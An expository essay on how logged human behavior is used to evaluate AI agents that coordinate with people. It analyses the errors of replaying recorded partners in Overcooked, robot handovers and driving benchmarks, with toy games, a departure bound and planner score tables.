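# Evaluating how AI agents coordinate with people using only logged human behavior

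## Testing an AI teammate without a live partner

Human-AI coordination research is about agents that share a task with a person, such as a robot arm that takes an object from someone's hand or a program that fills one seat in a cooperative game. The most obvious way to test such an agent is to have people work with it and measure what each pair achieves. To reduce costs, researchers often judge the agent using recordings of people who did the task earlier with someone else.

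Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every timestep, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or "interacts" with what is in front of them. Most of the kitchens are deliberately awkward. In Coordination Ring, for example, cooks going in opposite directions block each other until one gives way. The game is still the usual test of cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use it for this purpose.

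Carroll and colleagues had pairs of people play online and recorded them. Suppose we replace one person in a recording with an AI agent. The AI is the *tested agent*, the person it replaces is the *logged teammate*, and the person who stays is the *partner*. Testing the agent this way is difficult because the partner's moves are fixed and were responses to the logged teammate.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An AI agent is built with one, and researchers treat a person as having one too. An *episode* is one run of the task, which lasts 400 timesteps in the Overcooked tests. The *team return* is the total number of points earned in an episode, so nine soups at 20 points each make a return of 180. A *log* is a collection of recorded episodes. The Overcooked log records the state of the kitchen, both players' actions and the points earned at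 every timestep. It is small, with between 12 and 17 usable games of about 1,200 timesteps for each of five kitchens.

### The score belongs to the pair

Write J(agent, human) for the team return we should expect when the agent's policy picks one player's actions and the human's policy picks the other's:

J(agent, human) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ is the points the team earns at the first timestep, T is the length of the episode, and E is the average over all randomness, including both players' choices. The *live score* is this quantity with real people as partners, averaged over the people the agent is supposed to work with.

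J depends on both the agent and its partner. In Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues observed agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves. For any given part of the task, these agents usually expected both players to move around the ring in one particular direction. People had no such preference, so the two kept colliding until the person gave way. The same agents did very well with their own copies. Going clockwise is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both players follow it. An agent committed to one convention can have a high J with one partner and a low J with another, so no single number J(agent) can describe its skill.

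Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, describe the partner as part of the tested agent's environment, which makes it clearer what a log is missing. For a partner who can see the whole kitchen, the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after the agent takes action a is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) × human(b | s)

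where the sum runs over the partner's possible actions b, and human(b | s) is the probability that the person does b in state s. The person's habits are therefore built into how the world responds to the agent. A log contains samples of that response, but only for actions the logged teammate happened to take. If the tested agent would do something else, the kitchen ends up in a different state and the person may do something that nobody has on record.

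### Why not run the live study?

The standard reasons for working from logs are that live interaction with people costs money, takes time and can be dangerous (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*).

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports a study in which 119 people each played three four-minute rounds of a cooking task for $7 and a bonus of up to $3. Payments to participants therefore totaled between $833 and $1,190. Most laboratories can afford that once, but developers want to test after every change to the training, and a study compares only a handful of finished agents. Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people at an average of $19.46 an hour, and each played 200 timesteps with each of six agents, for a total of roughly 88,000 timesteps.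 The simulator in which the same team trained its agents runs at around 30,000 timesteps a second, so it could produce that much play in about three seconds.

Small studies are also laborious. In *Co-GAIL*, Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2021) tested four methods for training robot assistants on three simulated tasks, including handing an object to a robot. Their live test, which they called a proof of concept, used only four people per task. With 20 trials per person, method and task, the test took 960 trials.

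Human evaluations are also difficult to reproduce, as Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. A second laboratory gets different people, and even the same people learn an agent's habits during a game and may carry what they learned into the next one. To deal with this learning, Carroll and colleagues had each of their 60 participants play with only one agent, while Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents. A recording doesn't change between tests, so two laboratories can run it against two agents years apart.

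Safety matters most outside games such as Overcooked. A bad driving policy can kill someone, so researchers want to test it without endangering the public. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) could check their driving agents on 10,000 traffic scenes because the other road users were recordings.

### Four uses of a log

*Open-loop scoring* is the simplest method. The evaluator steps through a recorded game and compares the action the tested agent would take at each point with the one the recorded player took. The agent's choices never take effect, so the recording continues unchanged and the partner cannot react to them. Dizdarević and colleagues include a test of this sort for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and have to rely on hints. The agent gives a probability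 for every possible action, and the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the action the human took. Treating the result as a measure of cooperation assumes that choosing like the recorded player is close to the same thing as cooperating well. But an agent loses marks for choosing a different action even when that action is equally good. Dizdarević and colleagues say that an agent can play well with humans without predicting their actions accurately, and they made this test optional in their challenge.

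An evaluator can also let the agent act in the kitchen and *replay the partner*. The agent's actions change the state, while the partner repeats the recorded actions in the recorded order. The expected team return under these conditions is the *replay score*. Wang and colleagues tested their robots against replayed human movements. They noted that the test scales because no person has to be present, but that the recorded human does not respond to the robot. The method is routine in driving research. Cornelisse and colleagues, for example, control one car and let every other road user follow its logged path. *CoPark* (2026), on automated parking, includes both this mode and one with *reactive partners*, which follow their logged routes but brake when the tested car comes close. A replay score equals the live score only if people would have made the same moves with the tested agent as they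 made with the logged teammate. That is a strong assumption in a kitchen, where the replayed cook will carry a dish to the pot on schedule even if the pot has no soup in it. The resulting error can make the replay score too high or too low.

*Reweighting recorded episodes* requires no new play. The evaluator keeps each episode as it happened and changes only how much it counts. An episode's *importance weight* is the probability of its course of events with the tested agent divided by the probability with the logged teammate. The weighted average of the recorded returns estimates the tested agent's live score. The human reactions are real, but they are reactions to the logged teammate's moves, so the method needs *overlap*: the logged teammate must sometimes have done whatever the tested agent would do. The evaluator also needs the probabilities with which the logged teammate chose its actions.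 In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) state two more assumptions about the partner. The partner's behavior in a given state must not depend on which policy the agent is following, and it must not have changed since the recording. The first assumption holds if a person steps aside because the cook is carrying an onion, but fails if they step aside sooner because the cook is a machine.

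The remaining option is to *fit a human proxy*, a model trained on human data that plays the partner. Carroll and colleagues used behavior cloning, training a network to predict the human's next action from the current state. They split the log in two and fitted a model to each half, so that an agent could train with one model and be tested with the other. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) still tests agents with a proxy cloned from Carroll and colleagues' recordings, alongside a study with real people. For Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues trained their proxies on far more data, over 147,000 games, and they offer each candidate agent 1,000 test games with these proxies.

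A proxy reacts to the tested agent, because it picks its action from the situation that agent has helped to create. Testing with a proxy assumes that it reacts as a person would, even in situations that are rare or absent in the log. A model fitted to a dozen or so games per kitchen is weakest in those situations. The Overcooked clones sometimes got stuck repeating a useless move, and Carroll and colleagues had to add a rule that made a stuck clone act at random.

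### Human-human and human-AI logs

It matters whether the logged teammate was another person (a *human-human log*) or a program (a *human-AI log*). The Overcooked recordings described so far are human-human logs. Carroll and colleagues also produced a human-AI log when their 60 participants played with three kinds of agent.

A human-AI log is easier to reweight than a human-human log because, if the program still exists, an evaluator can compute the probability of each action it took, whereas a human teammate's probabilities have to be estimated. But the people in a human-AI log know they are playing with a machine, and some of them behave differently as a result. Carroll and colleagues found many games in which the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would fail. They removed 41 recordings, some for this reason and some because the game was incomplete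 or the person never moved. They also dropped human-human games that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone. Both logs therefore lean towards people who were willing and able to cooperate, which is reasonable for fitting a model but less suitable for predicting how an agent will perform with people who haven't been selected this way.

A human-AI log also depends on the particular AI involved. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analysed 2,040 Hanabi games between people and one of three programs. Judged only by the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, the cards people chose to play had a 38 to 41% chance of failing with all three programs, but the actual failure rate ranged from 14.4% with one program to 34.4% with another. A log of games with only one of these programs would therefore be a poor guide to how people fare with the others.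 The people in a log may also be atypical. Two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human card plays in that collection, and the human-human games used for comparison come from a website whose regulars publish their own system of conventions.

### Cooperating with strangers

*Ad hoc teamwork* is the research problem of cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without having agreed on anything beforehand. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed it as a challenge to the field and proposed a test that replaces one member of a competent team with the agent being tested. Testing against a log makes the same substitution, but in the 2010 test the remaining teammates continue to act for themselves.

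*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating well with a separately trained or taught partner at the first meeting. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a strict version, in which neither side has data on the other or time to adjust, and the designers of both sides were preparing for this kind of meeting.

Coordination happens between two parties who can each respond to the other, and researchers seldom check whether their substitutes for a live partner preserve that interaction. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that artificial partners are the standard substitute, yet few studies directly test whether the agents that rank highest with them also rank highest with people. A study with 100 participants is planned to test this in one game. Logs contain real human behavior, but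 it is behavior toward someone other than the agent being tested, so it is unclear whether a good score on a log shows that the agent can cooperate with people.

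## What a replayed partner measures

Of the four uses of a log, replay looks most like a real test. The meaning of its score depends on where the partner's moves come from.

### A partner without a policy

A recorded episode contains the states s₁ … s_T, the logged teammate's actions a₁ … a_T and the partner's actions b₁ … b_T. In a live test, the partner looks at the state and then acts:

b_t ~ human(· | s_t)

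The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from", and s_t includes anything the partner remembers about the game so far. In a replay, the evaluator picks a whole recording before the tested agent has done anything, and the partner's actions come from that recording:

(b₁, b₂, …, b_T) ~ log

The replay score is the team return averaged over recordings:

J_replay(agent) = E_log [ E( r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | partner plays b₁, b₂, …, b_T ) ]

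The inner average covers the agent's random choices and any chance events in the task. *Replay error* is J_replay minus the live score, J_live, so it is positive when replay overstates how well the agent does with people.

The replayed partner is a fixed sequence of logged actions rather than a policy, so its move at each timestep is the same whatever the state. In a live game, the agent's action changes the state, and the new state changes what the partner does next. In replay, the agent's action still changes the state, but the partner doesn't respond to the change. The agent can still respond to the partner, so the replay score measures how well the agent coordinates with someone who doesn't adapt to it.

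Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, criticized the same substitution in the theory of online learning, where a player repeatedly picks an action and an adversary sets the loss. The standard measure, called regret, compares the player's losses with those of some other sequence of actions, but it scores the alternative against the adversary's reactions to the original sequence. "This is not a feasible situation", they write. They propose *policy regret*, which scores each alternative against the reactions it would have provoked. In one of their examples, the adversary looks only at the player's first action. If that action was y, the player loses 1 in every later round whatever they do; otherwise, they lose nothing in those rounds. A player who opens with y has no regret by the standard measure, because every alternative is scored against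 the same losses, even though a different first action would have avoided all of them.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. The paper attributes 45.6% of the override's effect to what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and the rest to the change in the patient's condition. A replay that held the clinician to the recorded actions would miss the clinician's contribution to that 45.6%.

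Triantafyllou and colleagues also define the effect an action has when everyone's later actions stay as recorded. This effect and the effect that comes through people's reactions do not, in general, add up to the total effect, because a reaction may matter only in combination with the changed state. For example, a cook may fetch a dish that is useful only because the agent has filled the pot. An evaluator therefore can't count on correcting a replay score by separately estimating the value of the partner's reactions and adding it.

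The result also depends on whether the evaluator replays positions or key presses. Driving and pedestrian simulators usually replay positions. *SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a test for robots that move through crowds, counts a collision when the robot hits a pedestrian, but the pedestrian continues along the recorded path. In Overcooked, the natural thing to replay is the recorded key presses, whose effects depend on where the cook is. Suppose the recorded cook took three steps right, turned to the pot and interacted with it. If the tested agent blocks one of those steps, the cook ends up a square short and interacts with an empty counter instead. The error can affect everything the cook does afterwards.

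### Game 1: a human who follows

Suppose an agent and a human are cooks who can meet at pot A or pot B. The human sees which pot the agent goes to, then joins it with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes to the other pot. The team earns 1 point if both end up at the same pot. With a live human, an agent that always picks A scores 0.9 on average, and so does one that always picks B.

Now suppose that the logged teammate chose A 80% of the time. The recorded human is at A in

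0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

of the episodes and at B in the other 0.26. The human's position no longer depends on the agent, so always-A gets a replay score of 0.74 and always-B gets 0.26. Replay understates both agents. It also puts one of them far ahead of the other, although people would do equally well with either. That ranking reflects only the logged teammate's preference for A.

A larger log doesn't help, because the replay scores just converge to 0.74 and 0.26. A balanced log, in which the teammate chose each pot half the time, removes the false ranking but gives both agents 0.5. No log of this game could give both agents the right score, because the recorded human is always at exactly one of the pots. The two replay scores must therefore add up to 1, while the live scores add up to 1.8.

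Even a perfect copy of the logged teammate's policy scores badly in replay. The copy also picks A 80% of the time, but it makes its random choices independently of the ones the human was responding to. Its replay score is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644, although its live score is 0.9.

### Game 2: a human who needs a signal

This time, the human cannot see where the agent is going. The agent can signal "pot A" before it moves, which lowers the team's score by 0.1 points. The human goes to A with probability 0.9 after a signal and 0.5 without one. The team again scores 1 point if both go to the same pot. In every recorded episode, the logged teammate signaled and then went to A.

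An agent that signals and goes to A scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, both in replay and live. An agent that goes to A without signaling scores 0.5 live, because the human has to guess. In replay it scores 0.9, because the recorded human is responding to the logged teammate's signal and the agent avoids the 0.1 deduction for signaling.

Replay therefore scores the silent agent 0.1 points higher than the signaling one, whereas with people it would score 0.3 points lower. The mistake matters even more if a developer trains an agent on the recordings. Each signal lowers the score by 0.1 and has no effect on the replayed partner, so training would remove the signaling that made the recorded team successful.

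Replaying the same log can also score an agent too low. A silent agent that goes to B scores 0.5 live but 0.1 in replay, because 90% of the recorded humans went to A. So whether a log gives scores that are too high or too low depends on which agent is being tested.

### A limit on the error

The error can be large only if the agent often does something the logged teammate did not do. To see why, write the human's choice as

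b_t = f(s_t, u_t)

where u_t stands for everything about the choice that the situation leaves open, such as a whim or a slip. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe agents in this way. Then imagine a live game in which the human has the same whims at the same moments as in the recording. We need to make some assumptions:

- People have the same policy f with the tested agent as they had with the logged teammate.
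- The replay and the live game repeat the recording's chance events. In Hanabi, for instance, the evaluator must deal the recorded deck, as otherwise the recorded hints would describe cards that nobody holds.
- The agent makes the same random choices in the replay as in the live game, and makes them independently of the recording.

Let a *departure* be any action of the tested agent that differs from the logged teammate's action at the same point. Before the agent's first departure, the recorded, replayed and live games all pass through the same states. The live human is in the recorded state with the recorded whims, so makes the recorded move. If the agent never departs, all three games end with the same return. If it does depart, the replayed and live returns can differ by at most R, the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. Averaging over episodes gives

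|J_replay − J_live| ≤ R × Pr(the agent departs at least once)

Reinforcement learning theory often uses this kind of argument. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) compares two policies by running both from the same random seed, so that they usually pick the same action, and attributes the difference in their results to the times they disagree. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) compares two environments that differ only outside a certain set of situations, so only runs that leave this set contribute to the difference. The closest match is *Dual-Frontier* (2026), which compares an environment with a learned model of it. Its proof keeps the two histories identical until they first disagree and adds up the chance of that first disagreement at each step.

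This table shows whether the bound holds in both games. In game 2, R is 1.1 because the worst possible result is −0.1 (a wasted signal) and the best is 1 (a meeting without a signal).

| Game and agent | Live score | Replay score | Replay error | Chance of departure | Bound on size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, always A | 0.9 | 0.74 | −0.16 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Game 1, always B | 0.9 | 0.26 | −0.64 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
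| Game 1, copy of the logged teammate | 0.9 | 0.644 | −0.256 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Game 2, signals and goes to A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Game 2, silent, goes to A | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Game 2, silent, goes to B | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1 | 1.1 |

In game 1, the error is always 0.8 times the chance of departure. After a departure, the live human ends up at the opposite pot from the recorded human. This turns a failure into a success 90% of the time and a success into a failure 10% of the time, for a net difference of 0.8. The bound is much looser in game 2, because the silent agents depart in every episode but missing the signal changes where the human goes in only 40% of them.

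An evaluator can work out the chance of departure without a live human. For one recorded episode, the probability that the agent never departs is

agent(a₁ | s₁) × agent(a₂ | s₂) × … × agent(a_T | s_T)

This is the product of the probabilities it gives to the logged teammate's actions. Open-loop scoring with the penalty −log p computes the same thing in another form, since adding up the penalties over an episode gives −log of this product. So although an open-loop score is a poor measure of cooperation, it does show how far to trust a replay. (The same product is also the top half of the importance weight used in reweighting.)

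The bound is almost uninformative for long games. If an agent matches the logged teammate at each timestep with probability 0.99, it departs from the log at least once in the 400 timesteps of an Overcooked test with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. To get this below 5%, the agent would have to match 99.987% of the time, which is about one different key press in 7,800, and nobody's key presses are that predictable.

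We can tighten the bound a little. A departure at timestep t can affect only the points still to come, so we can replace R with the largest difference in points still possible at t, weighted by the chance that the first departure happens then. An agent that follows the recording until the last few timesteps can gain or lose only a delivery or two. We could also count only the departures that would change the partner's behavior. If R is 1, as it is when nobody signals, this gives exactly 0.4 for both silent agents in game 2. But it requires knowing how people would have reacted, which the log doesn't show.

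### When the error is zero

If the agent always takes the same actions as the logged teammate it replaces, replay gives a correct score, but not a very useful one. The replayed games are identical to the recorded games, so the evaluator could have read the score from the log.

Replay is also exact if the partner's actions don't depend on the agent's. Arora and colleagues call such an adversary *oblivious*, and their policy regret is the same as ordinary regret in this case. A colleague who works through a fixed list of jobs without paying attention to the agent is close to an oblivious partner. However often the agent departs from the log, the recorded moves are still the ones the colleague would have made. As before, this assumes that any chance events are the same.

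Arora and colleagues also consider adversaries that respond only to the last few rounds. If the partner's memory is that short, one departure from the recording need not invalidate the rest of the episode, because the recorded moves again match what the partner would do once the agent has followed the recording for long enough. In a kitchen, the onions and dishes must also be back where they were in the recording. If the agent took the last clean dish, the partner can still be unable to find one after forgetting that the agent took it.

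Games with a single simultaneous move have no replay error either, because the human has nothing to react to before the game ends. If the human in game 1 had chosen without seeing the agent, and had gone to A 74% of the time out of habit, 0.74 and 0.26 would be the correct live scores. Replay error can occur once there is a second round, because by then the human has seen what the agent did in the first.

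Some replays should have small errors without fitting any of these cases exactly. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compares scripted conversations with simulated live ones for AI interpreters, and finds a significant difference in only four of twelve comparisons. That makes sense for an interpreter, whose constant departures in wording rarely matter. Two good translations convey the same message, so the other person gives much the same reply to either. In all four exceptions, the live mode scored higher, possibly because speakers who can react can clear up misunderstandings.

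### Recordings that wait

Handovers are a harder case because if a robot arrives two seconds later than the logged teammate did, the replayed person has already pulled back their hand, and the rest of the recording is useless. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) handles this by delaying the rest of the recording. The benchmark's eight tasks include handing over an object, lifting something together and hammering. The simulated person's movements come from motion-capture recordings of real people, made for these tasks.

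A recording can contain markers for the start and end of an idle phase. When the playback reaches such a phase, it stays there until the robot achieves a particular sub-goal, such as delivering the object, and then continues with the next movement. Simply stopping the playback would leave the person standing like a statue, and looping it would make them jump. So while the person waits, the playback moves back and forth around the moment t_I at which the idle phase began:

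playback time = t_I + v₁ sin(ω₁(t − t_I)) + … + v_D sin(ω_D(t − t_I))

The amplitudes v and frequencies ω differ in every episode, and the person seems to shift slightly while waiting. In HandoverSim, an earlier benchmark that Thumm and colleagues discuss, the recorded hand picks up an object, holds it out and then stays completely still.

The robot in Human-Robot Gym can influence only the start time of the person's next movement. The person is therefore not strictly a replayed partner, because what they are doing 12 seconds into the task depends on the robot. But the recording still determines where the hand goes, and it contains no response to a robot that grips badly or approaches from an awkward angle.

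Suppose a recorded person holds out a tool for 10 seconds before giving up. A robot that arrives after 13 seconds fails in an ordinary replay, though most people would have waited for it. Pausing the replay until the robot arrives corrects this error. But if the robot takes two minutes and the episode has no shorter time limit, the replay is still paused when it arrives, whereas a real person would probably have put the tool down and done the job without help. In this example, pausing avoids underrating slightly slow robots but overrates very slow ones. With pausing, the departure bound no longer counts lateness as a departure as long as real people would have waited too, but it still counts every other difference from the logged teammate.

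Thumm and colleagues also checked whether robots memorize the recordings. They trained on seven of the nine recordings for the lifting task and tested on the other two, using five different splits, and found only slightly lower success on the unseen recordings. This is good evidence that the robots can cope with new movements, but not that they can cope with a person who responds to them, since the unseen recordings don't respond either. They also mention that a robot trained in this benchmark has worked with people in real settings. That is encouraging for training, but we can't tell from this how close the robot's benchmark score was to its live score.

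Driving simulators make similar compromises. In nuPlan, the benchmark described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), cars can respond to the tested car by following a standard rule for keeping their distance. Pedestrians and other vulnerable road users still follow the log, so one scene can contain both reactive and replayed partners.

### Why replay overstates

The silent agent in game 2 benefits from something the logged teammate did. This can happen whenever the logged teammate kept the partner informed, for example by making eye contact or moving to a position that showed what would happen next. The replayed partner behaves as if the tested agent had done the same.

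Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *SimNet*, found a subtler version in a driving program that had learned by imitating people. At some intersections, the program would not set off until the cars around it moved. A replay hides this fault because everyone in the log, including the driver the program replaces, set off normally, so the surrounding cars move and the program follows. When simulated traffic reacts to the program, those cars can stay put too, and the program sits at the intersection. The number of scenes with this kind of passiveness rose from 32 in replay to 124 with reactive traffic, although some of the increase may be due to the simulated traffic, which had also learned by imitation and had the same fault.

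Replayed partners also never get confused or put off. An agent can hover in a doorway, pick up an onion and put it down five times, or abandon a handover halfway through, and the replayed partner carries on as efficiently as before. A real person loses time too, because they stop to work out what the agent is doing. They may also stop relying on the agent and start doing its share of the work themselves. A replay counts only the agent's own wasted moves and any collisions or missed deliveries they cause.

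Replay is probably most misleading for agents that do little. In a task that one cook can mostly manage alone, the recorded partner delivers nearly as much soup as before even if the agent stays in a corner, so the team's score looks respectable although the agent has not cooperated at all. A live partner might get annoyed and slow down, or might take over the missing work, so replay could overestimate or underestimate the score.

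### Why replay understates

In game 1, the recorded person can't follow the agent's lead. A live partner who saw the agent heading for pot B would usually go there too, but the recorded person goes to the pot the logged teammate chose. Replay therefore penalizes an agent with a reasonable plan for every difference between that plan and the logged teammate's, even where a live partner would happily have gone along with it.

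Replayed partners also never yield. If a car brakes slightly earlier than the logged driver did, the recorded car behind can run into it, as Bergamini and colleagues point out. Their driving program had 60 rear collisions in replay and 2 in reactive traffic. Some of the 60 were the program's fault, because it had failed to move off at a green light. *AETHER* (2026) also reports that most collisions in replayed traffic were not the tested program's fault. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) states that the recorded motion of pedestrians stops being realistic as soon as the robot changes course.

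Finally, a replayed partner can't correct for the agent's mistakes. Wang and colleagues let a person and a robot complete a handover anywhere in the space between them. If the robot's gripper is ten centimeters off, a live person moves the object to meet it, usually without thinking. A replayed hand repeats its original motion, so the handover fails. Likewise, a replayed cook won't pick up the dish the agent forgot, even if the live cook would have.

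Whether it is a flaw in the test that replayed people don't react depends on what the agent is for. Biswas and colleagues defend replayed pedestrians by arguing that a polite robot shouldn't make people change their path. Their 33 test scenes average 44 pedestrians, and they think it reasonable to expect a robot not to cut through streams of people in such crowds. They make the same argument for a hospital robot carrying laundry, which should keep out of the way of nurses and wheelchair users. But they accept that the argument fails when one person is walking down the middle of a supermarket aisle. That person would step aside for another shopper, and a robot that gets them to do so has negotiated the space well.

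I think this defense works for robots that only share a space with people, but much less well for robots that work with them. If the laundry robot scores well without anyone yielding to it, it has met a stricter standard than it needs to. In a handover or a shared kitchen, the partner's adjustments are part of the task, so a test without them doesn't measure how well the robot does that task.

Even in crowds, replay can favor one kind of robot over another. ORCA, one of the methods Biswas and colleagues tested, assumes that both parties to an encounter will help avoid a collision. It hit pedestrians in 8 of the 33 scenes, while a method that took wide detours hit none. Biswas and colleagues attribute ORCA's collisions to reacting too late. That may be right, but replayed pedestrians never help avoid a collision, so a method that relies on their help is bound to look late.

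Choosing robots that expect no help also has a drawback. In the simulations in *Prediction-for-CompAction* (Villacorta-Atienza, Calvo and Makarov, 2015), a robot that could count on pedestrians to make way often found much shorter routes than one that could not, and had fewer accidental collisions. Expecting no cooperation was better in some situations, so the ideal robot would switch between the two approaches. A replay can reward only the cautious one.

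A partner who never yields may, however, be quite useful for training. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) reports that robots trained among replayed pedestrians also did well when the simulated pedestrians could react. A robot that has learned to get around people who never yield does no worse when they do. This supports using replay to train robots to avoid people, but it doesn't show whether replay scores are accurate, and a robot trained this way will not have learned to signal.

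### Errors that cancel

A single recorded conversation can produce both kinds of error. If the recorded user answers a question the original assistant asked, a tested assistant receives that answer even if it never asked the question. If it asked a better question instead, the user's reply makes no sense. For this reason, *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken assistants, grades only the reply to the last turn of a fixed conversation instead of playing recorded user turns one after another. When *TurnFlow* (2026) replayed user turns from a conversation with one language model to another model, the scores moved substantially in both directions.

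Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. A silent agent in game 2 that picks a pot at random has a replay score of 0.9 when it goes to A and 0.1 when it goes to B, which averages 0.5. Its average live score is also 0.5, yet replay is wrong by 0.4 for each pot. An evaluator who trusted the log because the averages matched would be badly misled about the next version of the agent if that version always went to A.

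## Measured differences between replayed and reactive partners

The two games show that replay can make an agent look better or worse than it is, but they don't show how large the errors are in practice. Driving research offers the largest comparisons, because a simulator can run the same program through the same scene once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic. A smaller comparison in chatbot research covers individual verdicts as well as averages.

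Drivers cooperate only weakly. They try not to hit each other, but they have separate destinations, and the tests score one car rather than a team. Other drivers help mainly by braking or leaving a gap. In cooking together or handing over an object, the partner does much of the work, so replaying the partner could cause larger errors than it does in traffic.

The reactive partners in these comparisons are models too, not live people. If J_model is the score with such a model, then

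J_replay − J_live = (J_replay − J_model) + (J_model − J_live)

The experiments measure the first difference on the right. The second depends on how well the model reproduces people's reactions and could be just as large.

### Thirteen planners in three kinds of traffic

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) tested thirteen *planners*, programs that decide where a car should go over the next few seconds, on 1,090 recorded 15-second scenes from nuPlan. In each scene, the planner drives one car and earns up to 100 points for making progress, driving smoothly and staying well clear of collisions. It gets zero if it causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

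The other cars can be replayed, rule-based or learned. Rule-based cars use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's speed from the distance and speed of the car ahead. They react to the planner only when it is in front of them in their own lane. Learned cars use SMART, a neural network trained on nuPlan recordings to predict how vehicles will move. It receives the updated scene every half second, so it can respond to a car merging from the side.

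The table also gives open-loop scores. A dash means that there is no score.

| Planner | Method | Open-loop | Replayed traffic | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driver | recording | 100 | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| CaRL | trial and error | – | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PDM-Hybrid | imitation and rules | 84 | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PLUTO | imitation and rules | – | 93 | 87 | 84 |
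| Diffusion Planner | imitation | – | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 89 | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| GameFormer | imitation and rules | 82 | 81 | 82 | 78 |
| IDM planner | rules | 38 | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| PlanCNN | imitation | 64 | 73 | 70 | 65 |
| DTPP | imitation and rules | 61 | 64 | 64 | 62 |
| GC-PGP | imitation | 83 | 59 | 56 | 50 |
| Urban Driver | imitation | 82 | 53 | 51 | 43 |
| PDM-Open | imitation | 86 | 50 | 55 | 53 |

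Eleven of the thirteen planners score lower with learned traffic than with replayed traffic, and the average drop across all thirteen is 5.7 points. PlanTF, which learned by imitating human drivers, drops 13 points, while PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, drops 4. Differences of a point or two may mean nothing, because Hagedorn and colleagues took the replay scores from earlier papers but ran both kinds of reactive traffic themselves.

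The planners rank in almost the same order in the replay and learned-traffic columns, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order). But the exceptions matter when choosing between particular planners. PlanTF beats the simple IDM planner by 9 points in replay but loses to it by 5 in learned traffic. The Diffusion Planner leads GameFormer by 9 points in replay, and that lead disappears in learned traffic.

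### The recorded human's lost points

In the first row, the human driver scores lower than several programs once the other cars can react, which looks odd. But this is the only row for which we know the live score, because the people in the log drove among other people. Their driving scores 94 on nuPlan.

In the reactive tests, the simulator moves the human's car along its recorded path while the other cars respond to it, so the human's car is now the one that can't react. If a rule-based car pulls away from a traffic light more slowly than the real one did, a real driver would brake, but the replayed car hits it from behind and scores zero for that scene. This is likely to happen fairly often, since *AETHER* notes that IDM keeps larger gaps than recorded drivers did.

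PDM-Closed's score of 89 in learned traffic, compared with 76 for the recorded human driver, doesn't show that it drives better than people. The recording loses 18 points partly because it can't respond to the simulated cars. This is the reverse of the usual replay error, in which the partners can't respond to the tested driver. Some of the loss also comes from simulated cars that don't behave like real ones, and the scores don't show how much each cause contributes.

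### A planner that cannot see other cars

PDM-Open plans from the center line of its route and its own motion. It receives no information about other vehicles, so it can't cooperate with them or even avoid them. Yet its open-loop score is 86, the second highest of the ten planners with one. On most stretches of road, the shape of the lane and the car's current speed are enough to predict what a driver will do over the next few seconds.

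When PDM-Open's choices take effect, its score falls to 50, the lowest of all the planners in replayed traffic. It scores slightly higher in reactive traffic, perhaps because the other cars can avoid it. PDM-Closed shows the opposite pattern. It drives well, scoring 93 in replay, but it doesn't drive like the recorded human, so its open-loop score is 42.

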